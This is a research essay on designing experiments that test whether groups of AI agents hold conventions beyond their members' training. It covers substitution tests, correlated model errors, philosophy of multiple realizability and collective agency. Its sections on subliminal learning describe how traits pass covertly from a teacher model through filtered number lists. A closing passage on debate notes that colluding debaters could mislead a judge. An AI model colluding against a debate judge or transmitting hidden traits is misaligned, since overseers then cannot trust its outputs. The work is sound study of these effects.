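A report's layout has no right answer, so open-ended prompts are a closer comparison. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each of 25 models answer each of 100 such prompts 50 times, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and the similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt typically exceeded 0.8. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared whole phrases when describing a line of phone cases. Jiang and colleagues suggested shared data pipelines and machine-written training text as possible causes, but couldn't check because companies keep training details private.

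Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the resemblance. Two answers to the same prompt typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Pairs in the original data still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did, so some convergence remains.

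Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from three companies for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. People have used this metaphor since antiquity, and without a set of human answers we can't tell whether the models are more uniform than people. Either way, if a group of agents keeps calling time a river after all its original members have been replaced, the new members would probably have done so on their own.

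### Substitutes trained on the group's output

An experimenter might prepare an unfamiliar model for the job by fine-tuning it on the group's old work, after removing every visible trace of the practice under test. Research on subliminal learning suggests that the model may still pick up the practice.

Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an experiment on it works. Researchers prompt a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes chooses cats, although the training data never mentioned them. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the transfer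 depends on a few positions in the lists where teachers with different traits would write different things. Excluding those positions from the student's training mostly removes the effect.

Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed through number lists mainly when teacher and student shared a base model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student was trained on a million lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats, and then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same lists named cats in a few percent of answers, up from none in 1,000 before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

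The effect is fragile even between closely related models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found essentially no effect in the model Ministral. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they retrained all of a student's weights instead of only a small add-on. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when given the same system prompt as during fine-tuning, but in only 12.9% when the system prompt was empty.

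The risk is therefore greatest for a substitute that shares its base model with the agents whose work it learns from. If such a substitute learned from the office's old reports, it might pick up the old writers' habits even after the experimenter had scrambled the layout. A model from another family would be safer, but it could still pick up some habits because the reports are in ordinary language. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which traits passed between families through natural-language text, but barely through numbers. The experimenter would do better to keep the group's output out of the substitutes' training and let them read it only after they join.

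### How many substitutes ten agents are worth

Survey statisticians have a standard way to express how much correlated observations overlap. Suppose that each of n substitutes has the same probability p of showing a habit when it works alone, and that r is the average correlation between two of them. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds up the variances and covariances to get the variance of the share that show the habit:

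p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For m independent substitutes, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent substitutes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Average correlation r | 5 substitutes | 10 substitutes | 100 substitutes | Limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
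| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

With a correlation of 0.6 between substitutes, ten of them provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones. Adding thousands more could not raise that number above 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

Researchers have measured such correlations between language models' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate logically and compared their answers with the majority answer from 100 people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models. Its effective number in the table below comes from applying the formula to its average correlation.

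| Source | Panel | Members | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five open-weight models, with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Those six and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
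| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Family names predict these correlations poorly. In Hossain and colleagues' results, judges from the same family made less similar errors than judges from different families on one dataset and more similar errors on another. Two Qwen judges that differed only in the random seed of their last training stage correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, less than GPT, Claude and Grok did with each other. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between same-family pairs and other pairs when 15 small models estimated unknown quantities.

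The correlation between two models also depends on the task. Claude's and Gemini's forecasting errors correlated at 0.74, but *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between a Claude model and a Gemini model on 62 other tasks. Different model versions may explain part of that gap. An experimenter still can't assume that a correlation from a published benchmark applies to the layout of reports.

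Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. It also does not give the chance that every substitute has the habit already, which is what matters when a practice survives complete turnover. Suppose that each of ten substitutes has a 0.3 chance of putting the recommendation first when alone. If they are independent, the chance that all ten do so is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Now suppose that, with probability r, some shared influence settles the matter for all ten at once, and that otherwise each one's habit is independent. Any two substitutes then have a correlation of r, and the chance that all ten have the habit is

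0.3r + (1 − r) × 0.3¹⁰.

This comes to 0.03 when r is 0.1 and 0.18 when r is 0.6. If a collective layout has a 0.9 chance of surviving, its survival favours a collective strategy by 30 to 1 when r is 0.1 but only 5 to 1 when r is 0.6. For ten copies of one unrelated model, r is 1 and the ratio falls to 3 to 1, as in the earlier example. Going from ten substitutes to a hundred would barely change these ratios, because nearly all the risk comes from the shared influence. Such unanimity happens in practice. In Kohli's panel, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence would predict fewer than one.

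### Screening candidates alone

An experimenter should therefore choose substitutes by how they do the group's task alone. In the office, each candidate might write up the same 50 incidents before it has seen any of the group's reports. Candidates that rarely put the recommendation first are suitable. If a candidate never does so in 50 reports, the experimenter can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 6%. When there are many candidates, some will score low by luck, so the chosen ones are worth testing again on new incidents.

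This solo test should use the same prompt that the substitute will have in the group. Nief and colleagues' student model, which favored wolves, would have seemed almost normal under an empty system prompt. Ordinary changes of wording also matter. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for less predictable metaphors, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify.

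The substitutes should also differ from each other. If ten candidates all put the evidence first, none of them starts out with the group's layout, but they may share a tendency that the solo test can't reveal, such as one that appears only when agents interact. Variety makes it less likely that all ten share such a tendency.

To measure how alike two candidates are, the experimenter can note which of the 50 incidents led each of them to use the layout and calculate the correlation. This number is easy to misread when one candidate uses the layout much more often than the other. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) shows that if their rates are p and q, with p the higher, the correlation cannot exceed

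√(q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))).

If two candidates have rates of 60% and 10%, the correlation between them can be at most 0.27. A measured correlation of 0.27 then means that they overlap as much as their rates allow, and dividing it by the maximum gives 1. This adjusted correlation is better for comparing pairs, but the unadjusted one belongs in the effective-number formula.

The experimenter should report these correlations together with the number of lineages. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) recommends that researchers who sample repeatedly from models report the effective number and its limit alongside the nominal count. Ten agents running on three unrelated models should count as at most three substitutes. Repeated trials with one model add little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings by the same model were worth between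 one and two independent ratings.

Developers don't always disclose which models they built on, but weights can reveal it. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents statistical tests that compare two models' weights to check whether they were trained independently. The tests count two models as independent even if they learned from the same data, as long as they started from separate random weights. Two such models could still have picked up the same habit from the data, so passing the test can't replace the solo screening. The screening covers only the situations the experimenter thought to include, so counting lineages gives some protection against shared habits that appear in other situations.

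### The cost of variety

Substitutes chosen for being different may be unfit for the role. Kim, Goel, Hossain and their colleagues all found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes, so the most different substitutes may also be weaker. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to the six commercial ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but average accuracy fell from 89% to 78%. A majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. Even competent substitutes may fail to coordinate with the group, as the Yi agents did in the naming game.

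However, the substitutes need to differ only in the behaviour under test. A new writer can describe incidents as well as the old ones and still prefer another layout. The experimenter can reject any candidate below a minimum standard of competence, even if this lowers the effective number. Ron and colleagues rejected 21 of their 69 attempts in this way. The remaining programs still varied enough for voting to help, since majority votes among three of them cut average failures per million inputs from 387 to 131.

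The competence test must not favour the group's habit. Knight and Leveson gave each program a different set of 200 acceptance tests, because a common set might have filtered out the shared faults they wanted to study. In the office, a grader who marks candidates down for an unfamiliar layout would select writers that resemble the old ones. A fairer grader would check only whether each report has the facts right and makes a sensible recommendation.

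The objection is much stronger when nearly every competent model already has the habit. The experimenter then has to test a more arbitrary feature of the group's behaviour. If a group always compares time to a river, it would be hard to find substitutes without that habit among the 15 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. It should be easy if the group always compares time to a glacier, because only 2.9% of the models' answers did so.

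## What multiple realizability adds

Suppose an experimenter replaces the old report writers with agents that work quite differently, and the office's odd report layout survives. This seems to show more than that some newcomers learned a habit. It suggests that the layout doesn't depend on what kind of agent writes the reports. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, which means that different lower-level makeups can produce the same higher-level state or pattern.

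### From minds to groups

Hilary Putnam introduced the idea in the 1960s in an argument about minds. An octopus can presumably feel pain, although its nervous system is very unlike a human's, so pain is unlikely to be identical with one type of brain state. In *Special Sciences* (1974), Jerry Fodor extended the argument to other fields, including economics. People have paid each other with coins, strings of shells and signed cheques. An economic law about payments covers all of these, though they have little in common physically.

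Philosophers of social science have applied the same reasoning to groups. Governments made up of very different people may respond to a threat in the same way, so an explanation that mentions only the individuals in one government could miss what the cases share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* uses "methodological holism" both for the view that group-level explanations are indispensable and for the view that they don't always need an accompanying account of the individuals.

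List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, look for a middle position. They accept that individuals' attitudes and actions produce all political phenomena, but think an explanation must refer to the group level when a social regularity is robust to changes in the individuals behind it. Philip Pettit's (2014) notion of internal robustness is similar. A group's pattern of behaviour is internally robust if it would continue despite changes inside the group, such as in who the members are or what they think.

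List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, give a reason for explaining an outcome at a higher level. They treat a cause as something that makes a difference, meaning that the effect occurs when the cause is present and would not have occurred without it. Suppose a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a motion, and Ann, Ben, Carla and Dev vote for it. If Dev had been ill, his deputy would have voted the same way. The motion would still have passed without this set of four voters, but not without a majority, so the majority made the difference.

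The majority is a realization-insensitive cause, meaning that its effect doesn't depend on which lower-level facts produce the majority. If there had been no deputy and the other three members had been opposed, Dev's vote would have been decisive, so the particular set of voters would have made a difference too.

Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, objects that List and Menzies put too much weight on the distinction between sensitive and insensitive causes. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, questions whether a more general explanation, which covers many cases, is better than one that gives more detail about a single case. Which is preferable depends on what the person asking wants to know. An experimenter can accept both objections and still use the idea of difference-making, as long as they don't conclude that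 the members play no causal part.

In the office, the argument would be that new reports put the recommendation first even when very different agents write them, so the layout depends on something about the group rather than on the agents' makeup.

The last step goes too far. If the layout survives across different makeups, that is evidence that the makeup makes no difference, but it doesn't show what does. Multiple realizability leaves other explanations open, such as the old reports in the shared folder and the demands of the job. To show that the office's past makes the difference, an experimenter would also need evidence that a different past would have led to a different layout.

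### Corkscrews and new realizations

The argument also depends on how much the members differ. Any two agents differ in some way, but if they differ only in something trivial, such as a serial number, a practice's surviving the replacement of one by the other is little evidence that the practice is robust.

Lawrence Shapiro discussed this problem in *Multiple Realizations* (2000), using corkscrews. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour don't realize the corkscrew in different ways, because colour has nothing to do with removing corks. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design don't either, because although the metal matters to the job, both metals contribute the same thing, rigidity. A waiter's corkscrew and a winged corkscrew are a better case of multiple realization, because they pull the cork out by different mechanisms, a single lever in the first and a pair of toothed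 arms in the second.

Thomas Polger and Shapiro turned this idea into criteria in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). Two things realize a kind in different ways only if they meet four conditions:

1. One way of classifying things puts them in the same kind. Both are corkscrews.
2. Another way of classifying things puts them in different kinds. An engineer would distinguish a single lever from a pair of toothed arms.
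3. The features that separate them in the engineer's classification are among those that make them both corkscrews. The lever and the arms are what pull the cork.
4. The difference is more than the variation that the kind already allows. If one waiter's corkscrew merely pulls a little harder than another, they don't count as two realizations.

To apply the criteria to agents, an experimenter has to specify the job. For a layout convention, the job is to find out how the office lays out its reports and do the same. The table lists four possible substitutes for an old writer.

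| Substitute | What changes | Is it a new realization? |
|---|---|---|
| Same training recipe, new random seed | The exact weights, and habits that chance decided | Usually not |
| Same model, new persona prompt | Tone and stated role | Only if the prompt changes how the agent chooses a layout |
| New base model | Weights, and usually much of the training data | Possibly, but the name of the model doesn't settle it |
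| Script that counts the layouts in the folder and uses the most common | Almost everything except the result | Yes |

Changing the seed is usually like changing a part's material from steel to aluminium. The weights matter to the job and all have different values, but they probably do the same thing with the old reports. Seeds can make a bigger difference, as in Hanabi, where separate training runs produced agents with incompatible hint codes. But those agents follow different conventions, so they aren't two realizations of the same one.

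A persona prompt that makes a writer cheerful is a superficial change, like a change of colour, but a prompt can also change how the agent does the job. Suppose one writer's prompt tells it to copy recent reports, while another's tells it to keep whatever layout earned praise. Both may end up putting the recommendation first, one because its colleagues did and the other because that layout succeeded for it before. By Polger and Shapiro's criteria, these are plausibly different realizations, even though both writers run on the same weights.

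A new base model is harder to judge, because two companies' models may have learned from different data and still follow examples in much the same way. An experimenter could give both models the same invented histories and check whether they react to the same features. In one history, for instance, eight reports might put the summary first and get no praise, while two put the recommendation first and the manager loves them. If one model follows the eight and the other follows the two, they are probably doing the job differently.

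The script is the clearest case because it has no training and arrives at the layout by counting. But a script that always puts the recommendation first, whatever is in the folder, would produce the right layout without realizing the convention, because it doesn't find out what the office does. A group of such scripts would preserve the layout by fixed disposition alone.

The criteria for a new realization don't identify the best substitutes for a substitution test. A writer trained from a new seed may copy its colleagues just as the old writers do. It is then not a new realization, but it is still a good substitute if it prefers a different layout when it works alone.

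If copiers, praise-seekers and counting scripts all sustain the layout, the experimenter can generalize further and predict what new kinds of members will do without studying each kind first. If only one way of following examples can sustain it, the layout depends on that mechanism as well as on the folder. A convention that survives among copies of one agent may be just as much a product of the group's past, but there is less reason to expect it to survive among other agents.

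### Is there anything left for the group level to explain?

Shapiro used the corkscrews to present a dilemma. If two realizers don't differ in how they do the job, the kind has only one realization. If they do differ, they may have so little in common that there is nothing to learn about the kind in general. For example, an engineer can say a great deal about levers, but little about corkscrews in general except that they remove corks.

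Jaegwon Kim made a related argument about minds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, Kim thinks that physicalists who accept multiple realizability must either deny that mental types are genuine properties that make a causal difference, or identify them with physical types after all.

In the office example, the worry is that "the writers follow a house style" might be just a label for several unrelated processes. Some group-level claims are more informative than that. In the example of the identical drivers, the majority rule and the first day's traffic were enough to predict which side of the road each town would end up on. The calculation uses only the chance that a driver keeps left given what others did, so it would hold equally for people, robots and scripts with that rule. No description of a single driver's internal workings would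 reveal the outcome without the share of the town's drivers who kept left at the start. Shapiro's dilemma therefore threatens claims about conventions less than claims about corkscrews, at least where very different agents respond to each other in similar ways.

*Is multiple realizability a valid argument against methodological individualism? (2017)* raises a further objection, that relying on multiple realizability to reject explanations in terms of individuals makes it impossible to identify social entities and phenomena. If any arrangement of individuals could in principle count as the same group strategy, an observer needs another way to tell when the strategy is present.

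In a substitution test, an experimenter can loosen the definition of the strategy after the swap so that it seems to have survived. Suppose half of the new reports open with a recommendation and the other half with a summary that contains one. An experimenter who hoped for survival could decide that the strategy was really "lead with something useful" and that the new writers realize it in their own way. To avoid this, the experimenter should define the layout before the swap, in terms an outsider could check by reading the reports.

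### Swapping like for like

William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, approaches the relation between wholes and parts from the opposite direction. Instead of defining emergence directly, Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, asks when a system is nothing more than the sum of its parts. He gives four conditions for a property of the system to be a mere aggregate:

- **Interchange.** The property stays the same if someone rearranges the parts or exchanges them for equivalent ones.
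- **Size.** Adding or removing parts may change the amount of the property, but not its character.
- **Regrouping.** Taking the system apart and putting it back together leaves the property unchanged.
- **No interaction.** The parts neither strengthen nor weaken each other's contributions.

A property is emergent, in Wimsatt's sense, if it fails at least one of these conditions. Mass meets all of them. A wall weighs the same after a builder replaces one brick with another of equal weight, but this doesn't show that the wall has any weight beyond that of its bricks.

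Wimsatt's interchange condition almost exactly describes replacing agents with copies. On his account, a property that survives such a swap meets one of the requirements for being an aggregate, so an experimenter who takes its survival as a sign of emergence has the reasoning backwards.

Meeting the interchange condition also doesn't show that the behaviour is an aggregate, because a property can meet that condition and fail others. One of Wimsatt's examples is the critical mass of nuclear fuel, the amount needed for a self-sustaining chain reaction. Replacing one piece with an equivalent piece changes nothing as long as the shape and density stay the same. But the property fails the conditions on size and interaction, since two pieces that are harmless apart may be dangerous when brought together.

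The stability of a pile of rocks is an even closer parallel. The pile stays up if someone replaces a rock with an exact duplicate, but it may collapse if the new rock has a different shape. The stability depends on how the rocks are arranged, and Wimsatt counts it as failing the other three conditions, but replacing any number of rocks with exact duplicates wouldn't reveal this. Similarly, swapping copies for copies can't distinguish a convention in the group, which could be like the rock pile, from a fixed disposition that all the copies share, which is like the wall.

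The arrangement of the parts also affects what a swap can show. Wimsatt considers idealised amplifiers connected in a row. Their amplifications multiply, so their order doesn't affect the total. If the same amplifiers are wired partly in series and partly in parallel, only some can change places without affecting the total. Similarly, if agents meet at random, it may not matter which of them leaves. In an office where one agent hands out the templates, replacing that agent could have a very different result from replacing another.

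The substitution test can partly avoid Wimsatt's point if the substitutes differ from the original members in the behaviour under test. If the office's layout is a mere aggregate, the share of its reports that put the recommendation first should equal the writers' average when they work alone. Suppose the ten old writers put it first in 95% of reports, both alone and in the office. An aggregate would explain this. Now ten new writers, who average 10% alone, gradually replace them. If the layout were an aggregate, the office's share would fall to 10%. If it stays at 93%, the layout cannot be the average of what the members do alone, and the writers must be affecting each other or responding to something in the office.

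This comparison would not work with copies, because they would still average 95% when working alone. Wimsatt's condition refers to parts from a relevant equivalence class. For a test of layout, two writers belong to the same class if they lay out reports in the same way when working alone, regardless of who developed them.

Even a clear failure of aggregation does not show that the group's history matters, because a property of the whole can be emergent in Wimsatt's sense and still be explained in terms of the parts. For example, an electronic oscillator needs an inductor, a capacitor, a resistor and a voltage source, none of which oscillates alone. The oscillation depends on how these parts connect, but anyone who knows the parts and the circuit can calculate its frequency.

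Many groups of agents resemble the oscillator. In Flint and colleagues' large populations, the preference for a word was emergent because it depended on how the agents interacted, but one model's policy and the pairing rule were enough to predict it. Emergence therefore doesn't show that a group's strategy is independent of what its members learned in training.

### Different agents, same incentives

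Suppose the substitutes come from unrelated lineages, lack the practice when alone, and still adopt it after joining. Variety among the members can't rule out another explanation, which is that unrelated agents may each arrive at the same behaviour independently because it is advantageous.

Suppose two shops on the same street sell milk, one for £1 and the other for £1.20. Nearly everyone in town buys milk at the cheaper shop. Over twenty years, all the residents move away and people from other countries replace them, and the newcomers also buy their milk at the cheaper shop. They differ in age, language and income, and even in how they find the cheaper shop: some compare receipts, some use an app, and some check the price in both shops.

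Nobody would say that the town has a collective strategy of buying cheap milk, since each shopper would make the same choice if all the others stayed at home. Their choices depend on the price, which is a fact about their situation and not about the town's past. Yet the pattern would survive a complete change of shoppers, and it probably has several realizations by Polger and Shapiro's standard. It also seems to satisfy List and Spiekermann's condition for explaining a regularity above the level of particular individuals.

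The same thing could happen in the office. Suppose the manager reads only the first paragraph of each report. A new writer that normally puts the evidence first would notice after a few weeks that its recommendations are never followed, and would move them to the top. Writers from ten unrelated models might all do this. An experimenter would see that they rarely led with the recommendation before they joined and often did afterwards, and could easily conclude that they had learned the layout from their colleagues.

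A better control is to have some copies of each newcomer work for the same manager without any colleagues or old reports, since a test without the manager can't rule out the manager's influence. If these copies also move the recommendation to the top, the manager's habits are enough to explain the layout. If they keep putting the evidence first while their counterparts in the office change, the manager's habits alone are an unlikely explanation.

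Some incentives exist only when other agents are present. In the naming game, for example, an agent earns points for matching a partner, so it can't earn them alone. The points explain why agents try to agree, and the group's past can explain which letter they agree on.

A small change to the payoffs shows the difference between a convention and a choice that each agent would make independently. In Ashery and colleagues' game, a match earned 100 points and a mismatch lost 50. Suppose the experimenter adds 10 points whenever an agent says B, in a population that always says A. An agent that cared only about the bonus would switch at once, like a shopper after a price cut at the other shop. But if a share b of its partners say B, an agent can expect these payoffs:

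- saying A: 100(1 − b) − 50b = 100 − 150b
- saying B: 100b − 50(1 − b) + 10 = 150b − 40

B is better only if 300b > 140, so b must be above about 47%. An agent that switches to B while everyone else says A gets −40 points instead of 100. The population can therefore stay with A even though every agent would get 10 more points per meeting if they all switched to B.

If a practice survives such a bonus, separate agents are unlikely to be choosing it just because it pays best. The result is still compatible with a fixed disposition, since an agent trained always to say A would ignore the bonus too. A researcher would therefore need to change the incentives and also use substitutes that lack the disposition. If the practice collapses, the bonus may have been too large. With a bonus above 150 points, saying B would pay better even for an agent whose partners all said A, so any agent that responds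 to points would have reason to abandon the convention.

The shared-incentive objection is weak when a practice is arbitrary. For example, unrelated agents are unlikely to all put the fourth heading in green unless they have read old reports.

### Treating the group as one agent

All of these arguments concern what sustains a group's behaviour. Another way to look for something collective is to ask whether it helps to treat the whole group as a single agent with a goal. This approach places no requirement on how different the members are.

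In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that if we can't explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we are provisionally justified in believing that it is one. For example, economists model firms as if they maximised profit, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as rational players during the Cold War. List doesn't extend the argument to every coordinated group. When workers strike or villagers cooperate to provide a public good, he says, the individuals are still the agents, even if they share intentions.

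In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give a mathematical version of the behavioural approach. They ascribe collective agency to a group when its behaviour can be predicted by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. The members need not share beliefs or think of themselves as a group.

Jørgensen and colleagues use two causal models of the same system. The detailed model represents every member, and the simpler one replaces several members with one agent. They then consider interventions, such as changing what the members want. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if it gives the same predictions as the detailed model once the interventions and outcomes are translated into its terms. The group is a collective agent if the single agent that represents it in the simpler model acts rationally with respect to some goal.

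Without a further condition, almost anything would qualify as a rational agent. A stone, for example, would act rationally if it were indifferent to every outcome, because no action would be better than doing nothing. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it behaves differently in at least two situations.

A common design in reinforcement learning illustrates the definition. One program, the actor, chooses actions that a second program, the critic, rates highly. The critic is trained only to predict rewards accurately. Neither program directly optimizes for reward, but together they behave like one agent that does. The researchers proved that the one-agent model is a valid abstraction in a simple case.

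They also proved that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if each member's strategy stays the same whatever changes elsewhere in the system. The proof assumes that the simpler model keeps all the information on which the group acts and that real interventions can produce every situation that model describes. The result would apply to ten writers with fixed dispositions, since nothing in their surroundings changes how they write.

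The result doesn't necessarily apply to copies of one model. Their weights may never change, but the habit each copy settles into can depend on what it reads and whom it meets. Whether the result applies depends on what the experimenter counts as a member's strategy. The fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs never responds to anything, but the habit an agent has after some time in the group can.

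#### The same citizens under three voting rules

Jørgensen and colleagues tested their approach on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country decides how much to pollute, and citizens differ in how much they benefit from their own country's pollution and how much they suffer from the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how much each country would then pollute. They trained a neural network to translate each change into a change in the goals of five imaginary agents, one for each country. If those agents' rational choices matched the simulated outcomes, it made sense to treat the countries as agents.

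They repeated this for three ways of voting. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the greatest total benefit. Under median voting, it picks the middle of the levels citizens want. Under the random dictator rule, it picks the level preferred by one citizen chosen at random.

| Voting rule | Error of the model with countries as agents | Error when predicting no change | Improvement |
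|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule succeeded partly because adding up the citizens' preferences gives a country preferences of the same mathematical form as theirs. Median voting doesn't guarantee this, so its result is more informative. The random dictator rule may have done poorly partly because a lottery is hard to predict.

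The simulation kept the same citizens under all three rules and changed how they made decisions. A substitution test instead replaces the members to see whether the group's behaviour survives. The simulation therefore gives more direct evidence that collective agency can depend on a group's organisation, though only in a simple model where every citizen is rational.

#### Whether there is an agent, and where its strategy came from

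Identical policies don't count against collective agency on this definition. Suppose ten copies of one delivery agent drive vans, and each takes the nearest parcel that no other van has claimed. When a bridge closes, the vans on each side of the river take over the parcels there. Treating the fleet as one agent that wants to deliver everything quickly would predict this well, and the fact that the vans run the same software doesn't make the prediction any worse.

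The shared software counts against the claim that the strategy belongs to this fleet and not to its members. Ten new copies in another town would divide the parcels the same way on their first morning, with no experience of working together. The fleet can still be a collective agent even though its strategy came entirely from its members' training.

Conversely, agents that share a goal can fail to count as one rational agent. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents with the same goal. Each chooses 0 or 1, and they receive 1 point if both choose 0, 2 points if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If each does what is best given the other's choice, they can get stuck at 0, since neither gains by switching alone. A single agent that controlled both choices would always pick 1, so the pair doesn't count as one rational agent. It would if each agent chose on the assumption that the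 other would adapt.

A pair that is stuck at 0 because of how it started has something very like a convention. Its past explains its behaviour, and the same two agents could just as well have settled on 1. Having two possible stable outcomes lets history matter here, but also prevents the pair from acting like a single agent. So evidence that a group has a collective strategy is not evidence that it is a collective agent, or vice versa.

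For some safety questions, whether the group acts as one agent matters more than where its strategy came from. In AI safety via debate, two models argue against each other so that a judge can spot errors. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that the method could fail if the debaters colluded and in effect became a single agent with a different aim. The collusion would mislead the judge whether the debaters were two copies of one model colluding because of habits from training or two unrelated models that had learned to collude over many debates.

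## Separating training history from group history by experiment

Replacing members with independently trained agents changes the members' training but keeps the group's past the same. An experimenter can also do the reverse, using agents from a single lineage throughout and giving different groups different pasts, as in the example of two towns with identical drivers. This avoids the risk that agents from another lineage can't learn a group's practice.

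### Planting a convention

Suppose fresh copies of the office's model usually open with a summary when they work alone, and put a cost table first in only 5% of reports. The experimenter instructs ten founding writers to lead with the cost table and lets them work together. The experimenter then replaces all ten with fresh copies that don't have the instruction. If the new writers still lead with the cost table, their training probably isn't the reason, because it inclines them towards the summary. A second office is the same except that its founders lead with the summary. Hsing and colleagues' cooperation experiment had a similar form.

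Psychologists developed this design with people. In 1961, Jacobs and Campbell published an experiment based on an illusion in which a still point of light in a dark room seems to move. Groups of ordinary participants estimated that it moved about 4 inches on average. Other groups included confederates, who posed as participants and gave estimates of 15 or 16 inches. Jacobs and Campbell then replaced the confederates one at a time with new participants, and kept replacing members after the last confederate had gone.

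Mesoudi and Whiten (2008) report in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* that significant traces of the planted norm lasted for four or five generations after the last confederate left. Estimates then tended to return to the level of groups that had never met a confederate. This decay resembles the drift towards a shared prior in chains of learners. But the participants' natural tendencies can't explain why the norm outlasted the people who introduced it.

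MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, suspected that the planted norm had been too implausible to last. Estimates in ordinary groups spread over about 7 inches, while the confederates' estimates covered only 1 inch. They therefore planted norms 7 inches wide, one at 9 to 15 inches and a more extreme one at 15 to 21. Each group had four members, and three of the first four were confederates. Every member made 30 judgements, then one member left and a new one joined. The table shows how many of the group's judgements still fell in the planted range after all the confederates had left.

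| Generation without confederates | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted norm of 9 to 15 inches | 91% | 83% | 74% | 72% | 37% | 27% |
| Planted norm of 15 to 21 inches | 63% | 28% | 18% | 5% | 1% | 2% |

If the longest-serving member left each time, nobody in the fourth of these generations had ever met a confederate. In that generation, the moderate norm still accounted for 72% of judgements and the extreme norm for only 5%. The extreme norm also had a smaller remaining effect in absolute terms. By the eighth generation, the median estimate was 6 inches in groups that began with the extreme norm, 7.5 in groups that began with the moderate norm, and 4.5 in groups that never had confederates.

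Each norm was tested with only two groups, so the exact percentages are uncertain. MacNeil and Sherif also seated people twice as far from the light as Jacobs and Campbell had, which may have made larger estimates easier to believe. The wider range is therefore not the only possible reason their norms lasted longer.

For an AI experiment, these results suggest planting a practice that newcomers would rarely choose but won't find absurd. The extreme norm appeared in most judgements after one generation but in almost none after four, so the result of a single pass-or-fail test would depend on when it was run. The rate of decline is more informative, especially when compared with the rate in a group given the opposite practice.

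The instructions also need to be worded the same way for every group. Mesoudi and Whiten describe a 1977 experiment in which Lynne Zucker repeated Jacobs and Campbell's study but told participants they belonged to an organisation. The arbitrary norm then passed between generations more faithfully. A system prompt that tells agents they belong to a team could have a similar effect.

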